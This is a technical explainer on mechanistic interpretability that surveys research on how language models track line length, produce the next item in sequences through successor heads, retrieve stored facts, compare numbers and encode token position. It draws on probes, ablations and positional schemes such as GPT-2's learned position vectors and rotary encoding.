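# How language models count, step through ordered sequences and track position

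## What counting asks of a model that reads tokens

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and passes each one to the model as an integer. The model gives a probability for every token that could come next. The integers do not indicate how long a word is, where it falls in its line or how many items a list has. Models still handle such quantities, well in some tasks and badly in others. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain how they do this from a network's internal parts.

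Line-breaking illustrates the problem. Source code, old emails and court rulings often keep every line within a fixed width, and a model that continues such a text has to produce a newline at the right moment. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, gives two prompts that have an unstated limit of 50 characters per line and differ only in one number. In one, the last line is "element with atomic number 50, also called", and the next word should be "tin". In the other, the atomic number is 13 and the next word should be "aluminum". Both lines are 42 characters long. Adding a space and "tin" brings the line to 46, so the word fits, but adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the correct next token is a newline.

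A person can see at a glance whether the next word will fit on a line of fixed-width text. The model receives two lists of integers and has to infer even the line's width limit, since each earlier newline shows only that the previous word fitted and the following one would not have. It then needs the number of characters used so far, the number left, and the length of a word it has not yet produced. This is an ordinary skill for a language model. Gurnee and colleagues point to earlier work by Michaud and colleagues, who grouped the skills of a model with only 70 million parameters and found newline prediction in fixed-width text among the top 400 groups.

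The everyday word "counting" covers three different jobs. Succession is finding the next item in an order, such as Tuesday after Monday. It needs only the current item and an order that is the same in every text. Position is knowing how far a text or line has run, as with the 42 characters above, and it changes with every token. Totalling is giving the number of things of some kind, such as the apples in a shopping list. It also requires deciding which tokens qualify, and those may be scattered among thousands of others. There is no reason to assume that one mechanism does all three jobs, or that a model good at one is good at the others.

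### The parts of a transformer

These models are transformers, and much of the terminology for their parts comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Each token position has its own residual stream, which starts as this vector. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary.

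A layer contains attention heads and an MLP block. An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one and transforms it on the way. For the current position i, the head gives each position j up to and including i a weight A_ij, and these weights add up to one. It then adds to the residual stream

output at i = Σ_j A_ij · W_O W_V x_j

where x_j is the residual stream at position j and W_V and W_O are trained matrices. Another pair of trained matrices, W_Q and W_K, determines the weights by comparing x_i with x_j. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separable operations. The QK circuit, built from W_Q and W_K, determines where the head attends. The OV circuit, built from W_O and W_V, determines what it writes once it attends there. A head at "called" could attend to the latest newline, for instance, and that choice would leave open which part of the newline's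 vector it brings back.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, also called the feed-forward layer, processes each position separately, so any part of a count that depends on earlier tokens has to come through attention.

### Reading activations and changing them

The values of these vectors on a particular text are the model's activations. A single number seldom has a clear meaning, so researchers look for features, which are directions in the residual stream that a person can interpret. One feature in the aluminum prompt is active when the current line is roughly 35 to 55 characters long. To find features without specifying them in advance, researchers train a sparse dictionary, which learns to rebuild each activation from a few features out of a very large set. Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders are both sparse dictionaries. Crosscoders work across layers, and Gurnee and colleagues used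 one with 10 million features.

The logit lens requires less computation. It multiplies a vector from the middle of the model by the output matrix, as if it were the final vector, to see which tokens already score highest. This assumes that middle layers represent information in the same way as the last layer, which is doubtful for the lowest ones.

To build a probe, a researcher chooses a quantity and trains a simple classifier or regression to read it from a model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), reports that early probing studies tested whether a layer's activations reveal the length of a sentence. Before that, researchers who inspected the neurons of older recurrent networks by hand had found some that tracked the length of a line.

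Belinkov (2021) argues in *Probing Classifiers* that a successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it, because researchers train the probe separately from the model. Some of the probe's accuracy may also come from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang therefore proposed training the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting that score from the real one, a difference they called selectivity. Belinkov also describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on data where a property never varied, and so could not help with the task. They found that a probe could still learn to read the property from the model.

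A probe may also detect a property that is merely correlated with the one being studied. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe that identifies grammatical categories with 85% accuracy but may be detecting which word is present, since words and categories go together. A probe for character count could similarly detect the number of tokens since the last newline, which rises with the character count. The researcher may also be looking for the wrong quantity. Gurnee and colleagues say that they first tried probing and patching without much progress, and that in hindsight they were probing for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly.

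A probe alone cannot show whether a model uses a quantity. To find out, researchers have to change the quantity and see whether the output changes. In a causal intervention, they delete an internal activation (ablation) or replace it with another (patching), then let the rest of the model run. At the end of the aluminum prompt, Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average activation for the true character count and added the average for a different count. This changed the model's prediction of the newline, which showed that the model uses the count.

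### How a model retrieves a stored fact

The natural contrast to a count is a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France". An influential early account treats the MLP block as a lookup table. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the block, without its bias terms, as

MLP(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the input vector at one position, K and V are trained matrices and f is a simple function that, in their model, turns negative numbers into zero. Each row of K is a key, and the matching row of V is its value. The more strongly x matches a key, the more of that key's value the block adds to the residual stream.

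Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model with 65,536 such pairs. For a random sample of 160 keys, graduate students read the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly and found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. One key in layer 13, for example, responded to passages that end in a range of times. The researchers then read each value through the output matrix, as the logit lens does, and compared its top token with the word that followed the key's strongest passage. The two almost never agreed in layers 1 to 10. In higher layers, agreement rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. A typical input activated hundreds of pairs per layer, so the lookup blended many entries, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every value in that layer.

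Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where in the network a particular fact emerges. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The clean run yields "Seattle". In the corrupted run, the researchers add noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which usually destroys the answer. The last run keeps the noise but restores one internal state to its clean value, and the effect of that state is

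P("Seattle" with noise and the restored state) − P("Seattle" with noise)

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. MLP blocks contributed at most 6.6 points at that token, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers take a subject as input and output its properties, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. They then inserted a new pair into one MLP matrix to associate the Space Needle with Paris. On a standard test of such edits, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

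For the capital of France, the vector at "France" would be the key, and "Paris" would be among the properties it retrieves. Later work complicated this picture. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) reports that early MLP blocks load many attributes onto the subject, information about the relation ("capital of") moves to the final position, and attention heads there extract the matching attribute. Those heads often store part of the mapping from subjects to attributes in their own weights. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes heads that respond to the relation but hardly to the subject. Such a head would favour many capitals at once, which helps explain why wrong capitals appear among a model's top candidates.

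The claim about location has held up worst. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested edits to 652 facts that the model GPT-J can reproduce and found that edits do not work best in the layer where causal tracing places the fact. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made.

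The location also differs between model families. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) confirmed the role of early MLP blocks in GPT models but found that early attention contributes more in models based on Qwen. However, this effect appeared only when they blocked attention's output altogether. Cutting attention out of the traced path made little difference in the Qwen-based models.

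Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, go further and call the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". Using 2,000 prompts for each of two models, they searched for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject before the model can answer correctly. The sets averaged about six layers in Llama 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, counting the initial token vector as a layer, and they often skipped layers in between. In more than 80% of cases, a different, deeper set also worked. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether the models ever use these alternatives in an ordinary run. Such backups also make interventions harder to interpret, because deleting the component that normally does a job may change nothing if another one takes over.

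The key-value picture is still in use. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), which constructs MLP blocks that store facts, describes the evidence that MLPs store facts as strong. All of these accounts place the fact in the weights, but they differ on which weights hold it and how many steps it takes to retrieve it.

A model cannot store a count in its weights the way it stores a fact. Paris is the capital of France in every prompt, but "called" ends at character 42 in this line and may end at character 17 in the next document. A lookup table would need an entry for every possible line. With only lower-case letters and spaces, there are about 10^60 strings of 42 characters, most of them gibberish, and the model that Geva and colleagues studied had 65,536 entries in all. The weights can store the length of "called" with the space before it, which is seven characters in any text, and a way to combine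 such lengths. Succession is closer to a fact, since Tuesday follows Monday in any text, but the model has to work out positions and totals afresh each time.

### Three ways to write a number into a vector

Once a model has worked out a count, it must represent that count in the residual stream so that later layers can read it. It could use distance along a single axis, so that the vector for 42 points the same way as the vector for 21 and is twice as long. It could also give each value its own direction, at right angles to all the others, so that counts from 1 to 150 take up 150 dimensions. A third option is to place the counts along a curve that runs through a handful of dimensions, with neighbouring counts close together, much like the hours around a clock face.

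A probe does not easily distinguish a count represented along a single axis from one represented by separate directions or a curve. Gurnee and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the residual stream after layer 1 of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. They warn that this does not prove the count lies along a single axis. Separate directions would give the same result, because the regression can assign the value 42 to the direction for 42, 43 to the next, and so on. A curve that climbs steadily as it turns, like a spiral staircase, would also give this result.

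## How attention heads produce the next item in an ordered sequence

Finding the next item in a sequence is the simplest of the three tasks because it depends only on the current item. In principle, a single attention head could take "Monday" as input and output "Tuesday". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found heads that come close to this. The same head can turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", "January" into "February" and "7" into "8", so they named it a successor head. They mostly analyze one such head in Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters.

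### From "Monday" to "Tuesday"

A token can influence the output by a huge number of routes through the residual stream. Gould and colleagues isolated a short route that skips almost the whole model. They call it the effective OV circuit and write it as

W_U · W_OV · MLP_0(W_E)

Here W_E is the matrix that holds each token's initial vector, MLP_0 is the MLP block in the first layer, W_OV is the product of the head's matrices W_O and W_V, and W_U is the model's output matrix.

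For "Monday", the calculation starts with the token's vector in W_E, which MLP_0 converts into a new vector, r(Monday). Multiplying r(Monday) by the head's W_OV gives the vector the head would write if it gave "Monday" all its attention. W_U then turns that vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The head passes the test for "Monday" if "Tuesday" scores higher than the other six days.

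This calculation needs only the model's weights. It shows what a head would write after attending to "Monday", but not whether the head attends there in real text, which depends on the QK circuit.

The step to the next item happens after MLP_0, so the head can supply it rather than only pass it on. Gould and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B by reading the output of MLP_0 with the tuned lens, a trained refinement of the logit lens. The next item was the top prediction in fewer than 1% of cases. The top prediction was usually a common continuation, such as "time" after "first" or "morning" after "Sunday".

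### How common successor heads are

Gould and colleagues rated each head by applying the test to eight sequences: the numerals from 1 to 200, number words up to "twenty", ordinals up to "tenth", weekdays, months, abbreviated weekdays, abbreviated months, and the letters of the alphabet. The weekdays wrap around from "Sunday" to "Monday" and the months from "December" to "January", while the other sequences end at their last item. A head's successor score is the share of tokens on which it passes the test, and a head with a score above one half counts as a successor head.

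This threshold is fairly lenient, because "Tuesday" has to score higher than the other weekdays but not the rest of the vocabulary. Numerals also make up 200 of the 294 items in the basic list, before counting variants with spaces or capitals, so a head could qualify on numerals alone.

Gould and colleagues found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models, at sizes from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. These heads are rare within a model. The best head in Pythia-1.4B, head 0 in layer 12, scored eight times as high as the next best head. GPT-2 Large had no successor head, although GPT-2 XL, the next size up, did.

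Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of training. They examined the heads that help these models complete a phrase such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Successor heads emerged after a similar amount of training in models of different sizes. The heads' successor behaviour later weakened, but the models continued to perform well on the task. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the number of successor heads may fall while the remaining ones have a greater effect. A finished model without a successor head, such as GPT-2 Large, may therefore have had one earlier in training.

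### The index and the sequence

"Tuesday", "February" and "second" all come second in their own order. If a model represents this shared place separately from the sequence, one head could handle all three. Gould and colleagues proposed that the vector r is the sum of an index part and a sequence part:

r(Tuesday) ≈ v(place 2) + v(weekdays)

Researchers trained one matrix to extract the index part of a token's vector and another to extract the sequence part, and required the two matrices to add up to the identity matrix. The two parts of any token therefore add up to its original vector. The researchers tested the matrices by combining parts from different tokens. For example, the index part of "February" plus the sequence part of "Friday" should represent "Tuesday".

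The mixed vector represented the right token for all 500 held-out pairs. The pairs were new, but most of their tokens had probably appeared in other pairs during training. To read these vectors, Gould and colleagues had to train another matrix as a decoder, which by itself recovered 97.4% of 1,000 held-out tokens.

Roman numerals were a harder test because the two matrices had not been trained on them. Gould and colleagues added the index part of each numeral from I to XII to the sequence part of the first item in each sequence. "VI" combined with "January" gave "June", and with "Monday" it gave "Saturday". They report that the method failed only for I, V and X, which on their own could also be letters of the alphabet. For example, "V" combined with "1" gave "22" because V is the 22nd letter. These errors fit the proposal quite well, since the matrix still extracted an index, but from the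 wrong sequence. In informal trials, the index part of "triangle" gave 3 and that of "week" gave 7.

The results were worse when the researchers passed the mixed vectors through the successor head and checked whether it produced the next item. Accuracy was 90% on ordinary pairs but 12.5% with Roman numerals. The 90% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the training had rewarded mixed vectors for producing the same output from the head as real vectors.

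Many of the wrong answers were one place further on, but in the wrong sequence. "VI" combined with "one" gave "seventh" instead of "seven", and with "1" it gave "VII". With weekdays and months, most answers were unrelated tokens such as "MC" or "cs". Gould and colleagues suspect that the index part also contains some information about the sequence, which the decoder ignores and the head amplifies.

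This failure of the extracted parts does not mean that successor heads cannot handle Roman numerals. On the ordinary successor test with Roman numerals, every Pythia model with at least 1 billion parameters scored highly, though the original Llama-7B did not.

### Numerals that share a last digit

For numerals, the last digit makes up much of the index. Gould and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 512 features on the vectors r, mostly those of numerals from 0 to 500. For each numeral, they found the feature whose deletion most reduced the probability of the next number. Numerals with the same last digit, such as "3", "13" and "23", tended to depend on the same feature. On average, 58.5% of the numerals with a given last digit depended most on the same feature.

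Gould and colleagues averaged these choices over 100 training runs to get ten directions, f_0 to f_9, which they call mod-10 features, after the remainder when a number is divided by 10. One of these features is enough to make the head step forward by one. If f_3 alone is passed through W_OV and W_U, the tokens "4", "14", "24" and so on receive high scores.

A sparse autoencoder can introduce patterns of its own, so the researchers tried to recover the features by other methods. They trained a probe to predict a numeral's last digit from its vector. The probe's ten directions resembled the mod-10 features, with an average cosine similarity of 0.71, where 1 would mean that they point the same way. The probe also gave the right value for 94 of 102 tokens that were not in its training data, including number words, Roman numerals, months and weekdays. Among the 16 neurons in MLP_0 that mattered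 most to succession, the most common pattern was a peak at every tenth number.

Gould and colleagues tested probes for remainders with every divisor from 2 to 25. The probe for 10 tied for the best result on held-out numerals and was the best on other sequences. This is perhaps expected for numbers, since people write them in base ten, but it is less obvious that months should follow the same pattern.

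None of this shows that the head uses the last digit when it processes a whole token. For that, Gould and colleagues edited the vectors. They subtracted the feature for one digit and added the feature for another, as in

r(fifth) − k·f_5 + k·f_7

The number k sets the size of the change and depends on how strongly f_5 is present in r(fifth). The result should behave like r(seventh), so the head should favour "eighth" over the other ordinals, and it did. When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits succeeded in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months.

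### Where the last digit fails to explain succession

The mod-10 features could not steer weekdays or letters. When Gould and colleagues passed the ten features through the head one at a time, the scores for weekdays and letters showed no clear pattern. Three of the probe's eight errors were on "Friday", "Saturday" and "Sunday". The mod-10 features therefore do not explain how the head steps through these sequences, even though it can still turn "Monday" into "Tuesday".

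The probe for remainders on division by 10 identified four of the seven weekdays, while the probe for 7 identified none, even though a week has seven days. For months, the probe for 12 identified eight of the twelve and the probe for 10 identified ten. January was one of the exceptions. The feature f_1 behaved more like "November", which is month 11 and so has the same last digit as January, month 1.

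*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) suggests a reason for the trouble with weekdays. It studies how a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, works out answers such as the day three days after Friday, and reports strong evidence that the model uses the same neurons as for ordinary addition in base ten. However, the weekdays line up poorly with the numbers. In the output matrix, the number most similar to "Wednesday" is 17. When the researchers copied activations from weekday prompts into addition prompts, the answers were consistently four too high. They suggest that weekdays have no standard numbering for the model to learn, and they do not claim to understand how it numbers them. These findings concern addition in MLP neurons rather than a successor head, but an irregular numbering would also explain why the mod-10 features do not work on weekdays. Other researchers have fitted the weekdays in the same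 model to a ring, and *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examines that arrangement.

### A bias towards larger values

Edits that should have lowered a digit mostly failed. In two thirds of such cases for the numbers 20 to 29, the answer was ten too high. Gould and colleagues traced this to a bias in the head, which, for an item such as "fifth", scores later ordinals higher than earlier ones, even when the later ordinal is not the next one. The mod-10 features do not show this bias, so the head must also use information about a number's size that these features leave out.

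Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, had already studied a related skill in GPT-2 Small. They gave the model prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible continuation. They then subtracted the total probability of all other years from that of later years. The difference averaged 81.7 percentage points over 10,000 prompts.

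Hanna and colleagues found the parts responsible by replacing the start year with one ending in 01, but only along chosen paths through the model. In the resulting circuit, attention heads in layers 5 to 9 attend to the start year and bring it to the end of the prompt, and MLP blocks 8 to 11 make the comparison. Blocks 9 and 10 raise the scores of all later years, while block 11 favours roughly the next 50. No single neuron in block 10 raises the scores of all later years, but the ten most important ones together roughly do.

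The circuit accounts for most of the skill. When the circuit received the true start year and the rest of the model received 01, the difference was still 72.7 points. When the researchers swapped these inputs, it fell to −36.6 points.

GPT-2 Small also uses this circuit when it should not. For the prompt "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", it favours years after 1732. For "1732 is smaller than 17", where a larger number would be right, it repeats 32. It also fails to continue the sequence 1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703 with 1705, and instead spreads its predictions to either side of 1703.

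Head 1 in layer 9 belongs to this circuit, and *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) identified it as a successor head. The two roles are consistent, because a head that raises the score of "33" after "32" also favours a later year.

### What successor heads do in ordinary text

Tests on isolated tokens do not show whether a model relies on the successor head when it reads real text, so Gould and colleagues tested Pythia-1.4B on 128 random passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of training text. At each position, they replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its average contribution and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token.

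Succession was the successor head's main job, accounting for 38.2% of the benefit it provided. The rest came from other jobs. The head helps to form acronyms, such as "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (". It sometimes copies an earlier token, and it sometimes favours a later item that is not the next one, such as "third" after "first". With a different ablation method, the shares were 33% for succession, 11% for acronyms, 11% for copying and 10% for later items. The researchers could not classify the rest.

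Numbered lists gave a much clearer result. Gould and colleagues collected 64 prompts in which the next token had to continue a numbering, such as the next footnote or the "B" that follows an item marked "(A)". In all 64, the successor head made the largest direct contribution to the right answer of any attention head. They conclude that the head is necessary for this task. That goes somewhat further than their test supports, because the test only compares attention heads with each other. It leaves out the MLP blocks and does not show that the model would give a wrong answer without the head.

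Lan and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small prompts that list several people's birth months in order, such as February, March and April, and stop where the next month should come. They also used versions with numerals and number words. The model first has to detect that the prompt contains a sequence. Head 4 in layer 4 attends from one member of a sequence to another, but only if they are in order. Later heads pass this information to the end of the prompt, where head 1 in layer 9 attends to the last item. Removing that head lowered performance by 28% to 43%, depending on the sequence, while removing the MLP block in the same layer lowered it by more than 90%. The logit lens showed that, in most cases, the model did not favour the right answer before this block. Lan and colleagues conclude that the block is mainly responsible for producing the next item, and that the head may only strengthen the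 answer or act as a backup.

After "August", the tokens that head 1 in layer 9 boosts most include "eighth" and "ninth", but not "September". The head seems to pass on the month's position but not which sequence it belongs to, much like the mixed vectors that turned "VI" and "one" into "seventh".

How much a successor head's effect depends on later layers may differ between models. In Pythia-1.4B, Gould and colleagues found little sign of such dependence. In Llama-2-7B, Lan and colleagues found that removing one successor head lowered performance by 57% on numerals, 40% on number words and 27% on months. When they removed all 80 to 90 heads that the model uses to continue a sequence, it failed at least 98% of the two-digit additions it had previously got right, compared with 33% when they removed 100 random heads. The model therefore seems to use some of the same components for sequences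 and arithmetic, although removing so many heads at once is a crude test.

A smaller intervention supports the same conclusion. For questions of the form "If this month is X, and Y months pass, what month is it?", removing three of these heads made 37% of previously correct answers wrong, compared with 13% for removing three random heads.

### Do other model families use the same heads?

Gould and colleagues present successor heads as evidence for universality, the hypothesis that different networks develop the same internal parts. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tested a related claim on three models with about 1 billion active parameters. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different data. OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, sends each token through 8 of 64 specialised subnetworks in each layer.

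Xu tested three models on 118 five-item sequences of weekdays, months, ordinals or numbers, and all three usually predicted the sixth item. A successor head at the last item should attend to that item, so Xu removed the five heads in each model that best fitted this pattern. For comparison, Xu also removed five random heads from the same layers, repeating this for ten random draws.

| Model | Accuracy before removal | Change without the five selected heads | Average change without five random heads |
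|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 78.8% | −38.1 points | −21.0 points |
| OLMo 1B | 80.5% | −80.5 points | −57.5 points |
| OLMoE | 76.3% | −1.7 points | −21.3 points |

The selected heads differed between models. In Pythia 1B, the top one gave 91% of its attention to the previous item and only 7% to the current one. In OLMo 1B, all five were in the first layer, where removing almost any five heads does serious damage. In OLMoE, removing the selected heads hardly affected accuracy, but accuracy fell by 57.6 points when Xu instead removed the heads that attend to the previous token. Xu concludes that the search method carries over between models but the particular heads it finds do not.

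Results on the greater-than task were also mixed. All three models solved it almost perfectly. Removing the five heads that attend most to the start year lowered accuracy by 68.6 points in Pythia 1B, 4.6 points in OLMoE and less than one point in OLMo 1B. Although accuracy barely changed in OLMo 1B, the removal did reduce the margin by which the model favored later years over earlier ones.

These results weaken the case for universality less than they might seem to. Xu selected heads by where they attend, but Gould and colleagues define a successor head by what it writes, and many heads attend to the current token for other reasons. The heads that Xu selected in OLMo 1B are in the first layer and do not receive the output of that layer's MLP block, so they cannot use the path that Gould and colleagues describe. Pythia 1B may well contain a successor head that Xu's selection missed, given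 how well the larger Pythia models scored on Roman numerals. OLMoE could also have a successor head even though its previous-token heads are important, since those heads might help the model detect that the items are in order, as head 4 in layer 4 does in GPT-2 Small.

*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), a more recent study of counting in long texts, measures an attention pattern that it calls "successor-like". The paper uses this term only to describe where a head attends, without assuming that the head produces the next item.

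Heads that write the next item recur in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2. Xu did not apply the successor score to OLMo or OLMoE, so the study does not establish whether they have such heads. It does show that the heads responsible for producing the next item in one model may not have counterparts in another that look the same and matter as much.

### Is "Tuesday follows Monday" a stored fact?

A model could store each day of the week with the day that follows it, just as it might store countries with their capitals. It could instead store each day's position in the week and use a general step from one position to the next. Both designs give the same answers for an ordinary week, so only evidence from inside the model can show which one it uses.

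If the vector r really is the sum of an index part and a sequence part, a single head can carry out the general step with one matrix multiplication:

W_U W_OV (v_index + v_sequence) = W_U W_OV v_index + W_U W_OV v_sequence

For "Monday", the first term would raise the score of every item in second place, including "2", "second" and "February", and the second term would raise the score of every weekday. "Tuesday" is the only token that both terms would raise. The model would need to learn the step from place 1 to place 2 only once to use it in any sequence whose items have an index.

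For numerals, the evidence favours this design. The feature f_3 is not specific to any one number, yet it causes the head to raise the scores of all numbers that end in 4. Changing the feature for the last digit also changes the answer as expected, at least when the new digit is larger. The successful edits to months and ordinals show that the step is not limited to numerals.

The Roman numeral test shows that a place learned from one sequence can identify the item at the same place in another, so the model represents "VI" and "June" as having something in common. The test does not show that the head can then move on to the next item, because that step mostly failed.

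Even the general step may be a small lookup table. A head that turns each last digit into the next one needs only ten entries, far fewer than one for every number. Hanna and colleagues raise the same possibility for the greater-than circuit, whose MLP blocks might have memorised which years come after each start year. They place the skill somewhere between memorisation and a general mathematical ability. The model also has to store each item's place, since nothing in the word "June" shows that it is the sixth month.

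Weekdays are the least certain case. The shared features do not shift one weekday to another, and the probe for remainders on division by 7 did not identify any of them. Adding one to the index cannot explain why "Monday" follows "Sunday", so the weights must contain something specific to the end of the week. A model would gain little from a general step when it has only seven pairs to learn, so it may store "Tuesday follows Monday" as a separate fact.

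## How models track token position and output length

The word "Monday" is enough for a model to produce "Tuesday", but a token carries no information about its own position in a text. Attention does not automatically supply that information, because a head's output is a weighted sum, which is the same in any order. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains that if every token could attend to every other and nothing else marked their order, rearranging the other tokens would not change the output at position i. For example, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would produce the same vector at "bites".

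Models can get position from vectors added to the input, from rotations inside each attention head, and from the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

### Position vectors in GPT-2

GPT-2 has a trained vector for each of its 1,024 possible positions and adds it to the token's vector before the first layer. In GPT-2 Small, each vector has 768 dimensions. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, found that three dimensions account for 90% of the variation among GPT-2 Small's position vectors, and that within them the vectors trace a helix from the first positions to the last. Yedidia plotted nine GPT-2 models, and all except GPT-2 XL have a clear helix.

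The helix explains an earlier observation that many individual entries of the position vectors rise and fall like a sine wave as the position increases. The token vectors lie mostly outside the helix's three dimensions, so the model can add token and position vectors with little overlap. Gibson (2025) found that the length of the position vectors varies only moderately after the first 100 positions, which suggests that later positions differ mainly in direction.

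One use for position is to find the previous token, which GPT-2 Small seems to do without looking up the vector for the previous position. When each group of ten neighbouring positions shares one averaged vector, the model's output hardly changes, and its main previous-token heads still find the right token. The causal mask provides the finer position information. Some early heads spread their attention fairly evenly over all earlier tokens, and what they write depends on how many there are. This gives the residual stream a second helix, in nearly the same three dimensions as the first.

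Head 2 in layer 2 uses this second helix indirectly. Its attention scores are higher for later positions, and the mask removes everything after the current token. The head also gives a low score to any token that matches the current one, so the previous position has the highest score. On average, the previous token receives about twice as much attention as all other tokens combined. Head 11 in layer 4 aggregates the output of several such heads and raises this ratio to about 100.

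Individual neurons can also depend on position. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) describes neurons that activate only at the first few positions, whatever the text. To find other position-dependent neurons, the study calculates the mutual information between a neuron's activity and the token's position, which measures how much knowing one helps predict the other. It uses 2,048-token texts from Wikipedia, mathematics problems and code, and selects neurons using a mutual information threshold of 0.05. This test could pick out neurons that fire at regular intervals as well as those that fire only at the start.

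*Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs* examines position features in a sparse autoencoder trained on the sum of GPT-2 Small's token and position vectors. No layer has run at that point, so these features can only reflect the learned vectors.

### Rotary encoding

Most newer open models, including the Llama and Qwen families, use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which Su and colleagues proposed in 2021, instead of position vectors. In each attention head, W_Q turns the current token's vector into a query q, and W_K turns each earlier token's vector into a key k. The head's score for a pair of tokens is the dot product of query and key. Before this step, RoPE rotates each vector by an angle proportional to its token's position.

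In two dimensions, the rotation at position m is

R(m) (a, b) = (a cos mθ − b sin mθ, a sin mθ + b cos mθ)

where θ is the angle per token. The score for a query at position m and a key at position n is then

(R(m) q) · (R(n) k) = qᵀ R(m)ᵀ R(n) k = qᵀ R(n − m) k

The transposed matrix R(m)ᵀ rotates backwards by mθ, so the two rotations combine into one rotation by (n − m)θ. For the same q and k, positions 10 and 7 therefore give the same score as positions 110 and 107.

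A real head has more dimensions and divides them into pairs, each with its own angle θ_i = 10000^(−2i/d), where d is the number of dimensions and i runs from 0 to d/2 − 1. With 128 dimensions, the fastest pair completes a turn in about six tokens and the slowest in about 54,000. Some newer models replace 10,000 with a larger number to handle longer texts.

A head can use these rotations to attend to the token a fixed number of places back. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for heads that give such a token at least 10% of their attention on average. They ran 500 prompts, each cut to 6,000 tokens, through Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All three models have such heads for distances below five. Most of these heads kept at least half of their average share of attention at that distance when the researchers replaced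 the prompts with random tokens, so the pattern hardly depends on what the text means.

Cheng and colleagues explain this by looking at queries and keys before rotation. In these heads, the queries or the keys, and often both, are almost the same for every token. The score then depends almost entirely on distance:

score(i, j) = Σ_l A_l cos(θ_l (i − j) + φ_l)

Here l runs over the pairs of dimensions, and A_l and φ_l are nearly constant for a given head. Each pair contributes a wave, and the waves reinforce one another at one distance, such as one token back, and partly cancel elsewhere. The faster rotations contribute most of the peak. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) had already found heads in Gemma 7B that rely on the highest frequencies and attend only to the current or previous token. It also proves that a single rotary head can make this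 pattern as sharp as desired. GPT-2 Small, in contrast, needs several layers to find the previous token reliably.

### What the causal mask reveals

A model can learn about position even when no vectors or rotations encode it. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained models with no position encoding and compared them with otherwise identical models that had one. At 1.3 billion parameters, the model without an encoding reached a perplexity of 13.10, where lower means better prediction. The model with learned position vectors reached 13.05, and the one with the best method they tried reached 12.51.

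They then trained a probe on each layer to predict a token's position, from 0 to 1,023. The first layer's probe did no better than chance, but position became readable within four layers. By the middle of the network, the probes were about as accurate as those on the model with learned vectors. Their predictions were good near the start of a text and less precise further on.

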